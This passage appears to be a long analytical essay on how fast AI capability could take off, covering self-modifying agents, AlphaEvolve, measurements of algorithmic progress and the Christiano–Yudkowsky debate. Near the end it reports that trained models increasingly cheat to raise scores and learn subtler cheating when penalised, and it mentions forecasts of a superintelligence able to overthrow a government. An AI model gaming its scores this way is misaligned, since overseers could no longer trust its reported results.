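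Later systems have loosened some of the restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter how it chose parents or kept its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the success of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. This shortens the modification cycle from hours to the length of a single task. None of these changes adds to what the underlying model has learned.

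### Rewriting the code that trains the next model

The remaining option is to improve the programs, chips and data that go into the next model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on the programs and the chips. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Ruiz et al., 2025) describes a system in which language models change code directly and automatic evaluators score each change. The user supplies a question, a first solution and criteria for a good one, and the model proposes hundreds or thousands of modifications, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The best programs go into the next round of prompts. A fast model provides many of the ideas, and a slower, stronger model provides better ones.

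Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. This made one important routine in training Gemini, the company's family of language models, 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small example of an AI system speeding up the training of its successor. AlphaEvolve also made another routine, used in many language models, up to 32.5 percent faster, and found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.

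The two Gemini figures also show how little training time can be saved by speeding up one routine. If a 23 percent speedup saves 1 percent of the total, the routine took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than 5 percent. On a 90-day training run, 1 percent is about 22 hours. Engineering time fell much more, from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

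A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The report gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. These are a company's claims about its own product, and it presumably chose to publish the successes. Klarna's result could mean that there is much more to gain than 1 percent, or that Google's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to their own code.

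People still choose what AlphaEvolve optimises, and it will optimise a badly chosen score as thoroughly as a good one. Making this choice can take longer than the search. Google DeepMind could set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions.

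The computing time for a cycle depends mostly on the test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that each evaluation in AlphaEvolve has a fixed time limit, so the total computing time for evaluations grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. The faster Gemini routine was quick to test because it does the same calculation as the old one, so an evaluator only has to compare the outputs and time the two versions. A thousand such tests of one minute each would take a single machine about 17 hours.

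To find out whether a new architecture, training procedure or mix of data produces a more capable model, somebody has to train at least a small model with it. If each trial took a week on one set of chips, a thousand trials would take 19 years on that set, or a week on a thousand sets. So the quickest changes to check are usually those that don't affect what the model learns, like the pure speedups at the lowest stage of Yudkowsky's seed AI.

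AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It did this by rewriting a program that searches for such methods in much the same way that a neural network learns. Over 15 rounds of modification, it changed the program's starting values, its measure of error and its rule for adjusting those values at each step. The code that trains a language model contains the same kinds of component. But simple algebra is enough to check a multiplication method, and there is no comparable check for whether a language model has become more intelligent.

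### Are weights like compiled code?

The most common reply to the argument from opacity is that a neural network's source code is the code that defines the architecture, collects the data, runs the training and puts the finished model to use, and that the weights are the compiled output. Programmers improve a web browser by editing its source code, not the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. On this view, opacity rules out only the direct editing of weights, which an AI would not need to do to improve itself.

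The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both improved readable code without needing to inspect model weights. But a model's behavior is harder to predict from its training code than an ordinary program's is from its source code. Compiling usually takes minutes and preserves the program's meaning, so someone who reads a browser's source code can work out what the finished browser will do. The training code of a model that proves theorems may not mention theorems at all, because the ability comes from the data and months of training. A designer who changes a line of that code often can't tell by reading it whether the next model will be better or worse at proofs.

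The reply is right that an AI can freely rewrite almost everything that matters, but because neural networks are opaque, it still takes a lot of testing to find out whether a rewrite has helped. An AI with better judgement could waste fewer tests on bad ideas, but it could not skip testing altogether unless it understood much better than people do how training turns code and data into abilities.

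Defenders of the opacity argument also reply that improving the readable part may bring little further gain. They compare intelligence with sorting. Any method that sorts *n* items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. If intelligence has a similar limit, then each further gain in ability will need a disproportionate increase in computation, whatever the algorithm. Better code would reduce the computation needed for training but would not change that pattern. They point out that the prediction errors of language models fall only slowly as developers add computing power.

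Nobody has proved a limit for intelligence like the one for sorting, and even a proven limit could allow large improvements. Two sorting programs within the limit can differ a hundredfold in speed, because the limit concerns how the work grows with the length of the list, not how long each comparison takes. Similarly, training code that needed a thousandth of the computation would be a huge advance even if further gains were as hard to get as before. People also learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. The comparison is loose, because people have other senses and a brain shaped by evolution, but it suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist, whether or not today's networks could use them.

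## Has deep learning advanced by a few insights or by many small improvements?

Developers have made training neural networks far more efficient. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training its language model GPT-2. By early 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small training program nanochat could train, for $73, a model that did as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold drop in cost. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better training methods and better data.

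The argument against a fast take-off assumes that deep learning advances through many small changes, which researchers find by trial and error. If it advanced mostly through a few ideas, one more idea could speed up progress abruptly.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's score with a tenth of the computation, that is a tenfold gain. They count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because it also covers better training data.

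Hardly any test suits both old and new models. GPT-2 would fail every problem on a hard mathematics test, and recent models get nearly everything right on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used the overlaps between 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability *C* to the computation *F* that went into its training:

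*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they looked at families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

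*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very rough. Taking the Llama families one at a time gives yearly factors from 1 to 50. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered only the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computation so far, and estimated 60. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

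These figures don't show how many innovations produced the gain. A tenfold gain could come from one change that cuts computation by nine tenths, or from ten changes that each cut it by about a fifth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. It takes about 13 improvements of 1.2-fold to match a tenfold one, so small improvements could be much more common than large ones and still contribute less.

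### Undoing the improvements one at a time

The 2024 estimate implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss.

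Most of the improvements were small. A newer activation function improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44, and a better learning rate schedule by a factor of less than 1.05. The largest gains came from a better optimizer and from moving the normalization step, and each was below a factor of 2.

The gains also overlapped. Based on their separate effects, four changes made since 2017 should together have made training 3.55 times as efficient. When Gundlach and colleagues undid all four at once, they found that the changes had made training only 1.33 times as efficient, or 2.7 times by another reading of the training curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in the Model T, which makes the modern engine look more important than it is.

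Even with allowances for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this small size. They found most of the missing gain in a change of architecture. The standard design for language before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and has to carry whatever it may need later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back at every earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the loss *L*, less a minimum of 1.9 that no model can avoid:

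LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 · *F*^(−0.067)

transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 · *F*^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with computation *F* while using less computation, by a factor that grows in proportion to *F*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *F*^0.28. This advantage therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77 times for the training runs of 2017 and, for a transformer of the early type, at 352 times for those of 2023. The transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

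The other scale-dependent innovation corrected a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a growing computing budget between a larger network and more training text. For ten times the computation, the rule called for about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. This correction, known as Chinchilla after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it, hardly mattered for small runs but made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

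All the other innovations in the calculation were worth a factor of 2.6 between them. The total came to 3,360, still well short of 22,000, and the two scale-dependent innovations made up 88 percent of it. (The percentage uses logarithms, because the gains multiply.)

Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have been developers building bigger models. If they had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the usual measures would still have shown algorithmic progress every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger transformers of one modern design improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, and not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

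Their exact figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest network they trained for these curves had 29 million weights. Epoch AI objected that the results for recent models lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, and even further beyond the LSTM runs. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, though the two big innovations would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

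### Better models or better data

Epoch AI also doubted that a few architectural changes could explain everything. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, do not look very different as algorithms, yet progress of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold difference in their efficiency. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most progress within one type of architecture comes from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues could not detect this effect with the curves they fitted, since they trained and tested every model on text from the same collection.

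An experiment from September 2026 separated the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a public collection of training text and a published model recipe that included the publicly known refinements of its time. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, whose makers have published their full method. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered with a classifier trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

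The experimenters then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text collection, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 text, using budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each budget they searched for the best balance between the number of weights and the amount of text. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. From these scores they worked out how much more computation an older recipe or collection would have needed to match a newer one.

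At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0 times, and six years of better models gave 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement seemed largely independent, since a separate effect for each model recipe and each dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the newest recipe on the newest dataset beat the oldest pair by only roughly 15 times, or about 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, which overstates the total, as it did in the experiments with undone improvements. The yearly gain is also much slower than any of the central estimates for the field as a whole.

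One reason may be that these runs were tiny: GPT-3, from 2020, used around 30,000 times as much computation as the largest of them. Data quality may also matter less for large models. A small network has little capacity and benefits a lot from careful selection, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text, and a strict filter may leave too little data to train it. The experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it left out the later training that has produced many of the gains since 2024.

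The scores were noisy too. One recipe did better than GPT-2 at the smaller budgets and worse at the largest. A varied collection that included patents, legal opinions and program code did worse than the Reddit links, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose. The experimenters also picked only one recipe and one collection per year and mainly tuned the step size, so different choices would have changed the scores.

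The factor of 3.7 for models may not reflect the main purpose of much model research. Large training runs tend to fail in ways that small ones don't, with numbers growing out of control or chips running out of memory. Many refinements prevent such failures, which makes larger runs possible without reducing the compute that small ones need. Engineers also work to keep more and faster chips busy. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an earlier version of the blog post on nanochat, points out that large training runs still achieve about the same share of their chips' peak speed. Keeping that share steady as clusters grew took many small improvements, which barely show up in the usual measures.

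The September experiment agrees fairly well with Gundlach and colleagues on models. Transformers were already standard in 2019, and both studies found that refining them brought only a modest gain at small scale. The studies differ more on data, where Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of at most 3 from earlier research. It's also unclear whether progress in data came in small steps. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, while the makers of one newly filtered collection claimed a tenfold gain.

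### AlphaGo, the transformer and reasoning models

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo shocked most people who followed the game. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. A single-machine version had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

Most of AlphaGo's parts were already familiar. Since 2006, Go programs had chosen moves by playing out many random games from the current position. Other researchers had recently trained neural networks to predict experts' moves. Learning by self-play was older, and had produced a strong backgammon program in the early 1990s. AlphaGo added a network that could estimate from a position alone who was likely to win. When DeepMind trained this network on human games, it tended to memorise their outcomes, so the company generated 30 million positions, each from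 a different game of self-play. AlphaGo combined the network's estimates with the predicted moves and the random playouts in a single search.

DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo after its first success. Its rating was 3,144 when it beat Fan Hui and 3,739 when it beat Lee Sedol five months later, a difference at which the stronger side should win about 97 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 in 2017. DeepMind credited about 600 points each to using a type of network borrowed from image recognition and to merging the network that proposed moves with the one that judged positions. DeepMind's staff built a series of versions, each better than the last, but the public saw only a few of them, with months of work in between. Ordinary progress inside a project can therefore look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

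The transformer's first results, by contrast, gave little sign of how much it would matter. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a system for translation, and on a standard English–German test it beat the previous record by just over 2 points on a scale of 100. Attention, its mechanism for looking back at earlier words, had been added to networks such as LSTMs since 2014. The shortcuts between its layers came from image recognition, and other researchers had recently published its methods for rescaling numbers and adjusting weights. The new idea was to drop the part that read word by word and rely on attention instead. This let chips process all the words of a training text at once, which saves time but does not show up in a count of FLOP.

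Most of the tuning since then has brought modest gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that the core learning method has improved by another factor of 10 or so since 2018, though its author claims no expertise in training language models. Much of the transformer's benefit came over several years, as developers spent more on training.

OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. People had been asking language models to work through problems step by step since 2022, and developers already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. OpenAI used it to train o1 to write out long chains of steps that led to correct answers, and let the model spend much longer on each question. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much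 pretraining to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, the estimates centred on 10 times and ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20 percent to the computation.

About half of that gain seems to have come from the training and half from longer thinking, which takes extra compute for every answer. In Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking made the output 10 to 20 times as long. This split is based on the assumption that the model was its predecessor with only reasoning training added. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, and the largest gains came in areas like mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

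On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, in a strong setting, scores 2.28. Leading models have gained about 0.55 a year on average, so this step was worth nearly a year of progress. The following steps, to 2.51 for OpenAI's o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5, were smaller. Overall progress also sped up at about this time. Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change came five months before o1, which counts against the obvious explanation, reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found a similar change at the same date, but their method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in synthetic data that had none.

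### How incremental the record is

Most of the changes in deep learning have been small improvements, but a few changes account for most of the gains in training efficiency, at least in model design. Even those few look incremental when examined in detail, because their inventors mostly combined and adjusted existing parts.

Step 3 of the argument against a fast take-off is therefore correct that researchers work by trial and error, but it doesn't follow that their discoveries must be small. Researchers have also found large improvements this way. DeepMind found the Chinchilla correction by training more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitting curves to the results, which didn't require understanding what any of the weights meant.

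But these large improvements did not make AI far more capable within weeks. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction had their full effect only in larger training runs, and reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of computing power to develop and test, which could also slow automated researchers.

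Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from Gundlach and colleagues' results. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one commenter thought the results made an intelligence explosion from better software alone unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could know what a third would do. Two or three such changes in a decade are too few to predict how soon the next will come, or whether it will need a larger training run to produce gains.

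## Does incremental progress have to be slow?

How fast a technology improves depends on how large the improvements are and how often they arrive. People who expect slow progress from deep learning because its improvements are small usually discuss only their size.

Take an invented example. A company finds 300 improvements to its training methods, and each makes training 2 percent more efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is

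1.02^300 ≈ 380

This gain takes three years at 100 improvements a year and under four months at 1,000 a year, even though no step is larger than 2 percent. To achieve it in four weeks, the company would need a new improvement about every two and a quarter hours.

In practice, gains rarely multiply fully. If the 300 improvements overlapped as much as the four that Gundlach and colleagues undid together, the 380-fold gain would shrink to about 4-fold or 105-fold, depending on how one reads their training curves. Ability also doesn't rise in proportion to efficiency. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a 380-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 1.0 points, a little more than the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Leading models have taken nearly two years to improve that much. Doing it in four months would be much faster, but might still leave AI well short of far superhuman ability.

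One disadvantage of small improvements is that they are hard to detect. Suppose identical training runs differ in efficiency by about 2 percent because they start from different random weights. One run each with the old and new methods would be enough to detect a 20 percent improvement. To detect a 2 percent improvement with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about eight runs of each, and for a 1 percent improvement about 32. They would need fewer runs if they tested many changes together and separated the effects statistically. Small steps therefore require more computation for the same total gain, but they take longer only if there are too few chips to do the extra runs at the same time.

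Progress in OpenAI's models appears to have sped up abruptly in 2026. In November of that year, the company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text or code it has not seen before (lower is better). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The curve alone is not enough to tell whether bigger training runs, better methods or help from AI caused the change. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. If the bend is real, the company's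 progress on this measure went from slow to fast within a few months.

### Christiano's "slow" take-off

Christiano set out the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles in any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the 3 percent he took as normal. His basic argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world.

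A simple model from the discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little his definition has to do with sudden jumps. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that

total output = human output + AI output

If human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total nearly doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. This take-off barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was half of human output. The total would have grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the take-off would count as fast, even though output grows smoothly in both cases.

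The model appears in a comment evidently written by Christiano. He had put the probability of a fast take-off in this sense at 30 percent in 2018 and now put it at 40 to 50 percent. Even that kind of take-off could last a year or more, rather than minutes to weeks.

Gradual progress can still be fast. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared gradual progress to Mount Everest. Every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The post reports that the researcher Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was discussing, expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

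### Small causes with large effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in September 2021, starting with a passage-by-passage reply from Yudkowsky. He did not deny that powerful AI would have slightly weaker predecessors. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. He thought one could always find something "continuous on some level" in a technology's history, and that this revealed little about how suddenly the technology's effects would arrive.

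His main complaint was that Christiano too easily inferred a small difference in impact from a small difference in technology. A system with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system may have far less than 95 percent of its ability. AlphaGo contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

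An AI's success rate on long tasks can rise sharply as its reliability per step improves smoothly. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers an AI that must get 100 steps right in a row, with an independent chance of failure at each. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it finishes 0.6 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent it finishes 36.6 percent, and at 99.9 percent it would finish about 90 percent. If reliability rose quickly enough, an AI might go from nearly useless on long tasks to dependable in only a few months.

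Christiano responded to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution selected for reproductive success, not scientific ability, so scientific ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. In his view, the quality that people are trying to improve tends to improve steadily, while other qualities may change fast. AI developers will be trying to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano had given a reason why AI might differ from evolution but had not explained how much ability a given amount of effort would produce. Humans had still shown that a fairly small change to a brain could open up many new fields at once.

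OpenAI's figures give some support to each of them. During pretraining, developers optimise a model's predictions and do not directly train most of the skills that later make it useful. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 brought new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 37 to 40 to 45 percent. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Prediction therefore improved in small steps, as Christiano would expect, but its trend did not show when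 useful abilities would appear.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the world would notice powerful AI coming. Yudkowsky expected the economy to stay close to its trend until powerful AI arrived, partly because regulators and other institutions would delay the use of weaker systems. If he is right about the delay, a take-off could count as fast under Christiano's definition because businesses adopted AI slowly, even if the technology had improved gradually.

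Someone can expect AI take-off to be continuous and still expect it to be fast, as Christiano does. In his lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. This is a personal forecast, not evidence that such a system will appear.

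### If trial and error is enough

Some writers on AI safety forums use the argument from trial and error to support the opposite conclusion. Human minds evolved without anyone understanding how they work, and developers have produced capable AI without understanding how it thinks. If competent engineering is enough for further progress, an AI that takes over this work needs only to be a competent engineer. It would have to run experiments, notice what works and scale up a reasonably efficient design, but it would not need the genius to invent new branches of mathematics. So it might be able to improve AI without human help before it matched people in everything else.

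A comment in *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* adds that a loop in which AI improves AI might make fast progress before it is very smart or reliable, since evolution and neural network training make progress without being smart at all.

This changes the role of step 3 in the argument against a fast take-off. Yudkowsky's seed AI had to understand intelligence before it could grow fastest, but an AI that relies on trial and error can start with much less understanding. Neural networks are opaque, which makes each change harder to evaluate, but people have made progress anyway, so an AI would need less understanding to replace a researcher.

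The reversed argument also has weak points. Researchers who don't know what a network's weights mean can still understand a great deal about how training runs fail or which small experiments predict the results of large ones. An AI might need that understanding and lack it. A loop can also improve performance at one task quickly, up to a limit, without producing general gains, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. And an AI that could take over research at a lower level of ability would start earlier but have further to go before it was far superhuman. The reversed argument is therefore a better reason to expect recursive self-improvement soon than to expect all of it to happen within weeks.

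In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030, after thinking until that summer that it was most of a decade away. Within about three years, AI had gone from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to what he describes as solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI had progressed most where a proof or counterexample could settle a well-defined question. Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics.

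Patel replied that AI had achieved all this without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so working through a long list of arbitrary conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mostly want to know whether a recipe makes training cheaper or models better, and will happily use one nobody can explain. A machine that tried thousands of recipes would therefore be much more valuable to an AI company than one that tried thousands of conjectures would be to a mathematics department.

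According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, somebody could have invented the transformer two years before Google's team did. If so, the delay came from nobody combining known techniques, which a persistent AI with broad knowledge might do well. But Douglas knows which combination succeeded, while a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick it out from a great many others that looked just as promising.

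### What can AI researchers measure?

Patel's argument works only if AI research has good measures of success. The critic Cindy Wu objected that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Researchers can measure a chess program by how often it wins, but they have no comparable measure of good judgement or useful scientific work. Somebody has to turn those vague ideas into tests and collect data for them, well enough that an AI cannot get a high score by cheating. Wu thought this was most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel had skipped it by assuming that AI would automate the data work as well.

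*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures of AI progress: the loss on text a model has not seen in training, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast it could work out general relativity if its training data stopped in 1700. Patel also argues that improvements to learning methods tend to be general. For example, the transformer turned out to work for images as well as text, and reasoning models, which developers first tested on school mathematics and simple code, became useful elsewhere.

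On data, Patel pointed to the experiment he had paid for, with model recipes and text collections from 2019 onwards. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so he saw no reason why an AI that could do their other work could not do this too.

Loss is the most convincing of his measures because it takes little compute to measure and registers small improvements, but it is incomplete. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's curve showed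 little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning models. An automated researcher that judged its work only by loss would have had no reason to invent either.

Patel's other measures might have shown those gains, but a test that an AI either passes or fails, such as discovering general relativity, gives little guidance to a researcher looking for a 2 percent improvement. We also remember the examples of general methods because they spread, and even reasoning training did not help everywhere.

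There is also evidence for Wu's worry about cheating. According to Christiano, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An AI that ran thousands of experiments a day could also find thousands of ways to raise a score without improving anything else. People would then have to check the results, and the speed of the whole process would depend on how many they could check.

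Patel's claim holds best for changes that make training cheaper without making the resulting model worse, because the target is clear and false successes are fairly easy to detect. Wu's objection is much stronger for changes meant to improve a model's judgement. Another of Patel's readers wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, but replied that an AI could be poor at most jobs and still speed up the research that would make it better at them.

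### New ideas that come one at a time

Liang offers another reason why adding more AI researchers might not help much. In this model, a task consists of many small decisions. An AI can handle the routine ones alone, but a person has to settle a fixed share of new ones and check the results. A task twice as large therefore needs twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the effort each task takes, but doubling the size of a task still doubles the human effort.

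The model resembles Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that work in parallel. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest has to be done in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If nine tenths of AI research is routine, a thousand AI workers would make it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers could make it more than 10 times as fast. Liang thinks that tuning, scaling experiments and code optimisation could run in parallel, but that new architectures and training methods come one after another, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before.

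The model's simulations do not test it, because they use the same assumptions. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes human effort is proportional to the size of a task, and says that learning on the job is the most likely way for the model to fail. Suppose a person has to settle a tenth of all decisions. In a task with 1,000 decisions, that is 100. If the AI learned as it went, and its chance of needing help on the *t*-th decision was 1/*t*, the person would have to settle only about seven.

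It is also unclear how much of the search for new ideas has to happen in order. Idea B may make sense only after idea A has worked, but many researchers can look for A at the same time. If one idea in a hundred works and each takes a week to try, a single researcher will need about a hundred weeks on average to find one that works. A hundred researchers trying different ideas have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in the first week.

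Ideas that must come in order can still come quickly. Liang points out that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of such thinking in a few days. Liang also exempts work with a fully specified goal that a machine can check, such as the search for good training settings, because human effort there need not grow with the size of the task. Patel and Wu disagree about how much of AI research falls under this exemption.

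The AI Futures Project, which expects fully automated AI research in 2027, also treats the choice of ideas as the main remaining obstacle. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the project's forecasters think people are still needed because they have better ideas than AI and better "research taste", the ability to guess which experiments are worth running. Tests of AI on open-ended research are relevant to how long people will keep this advantage.

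If twenty ideas have to come in order, and each needs a week-long training run before anyone can find the next, even AI researchers with perfect taste would need at least twenty weeks. Adding more researchers or having them think faster wouldn't lower that minimum. A four-week fast take-off would have time for only four such ideas. If an hour-long test were enough for each idea, all twenty tests would take less than a day.

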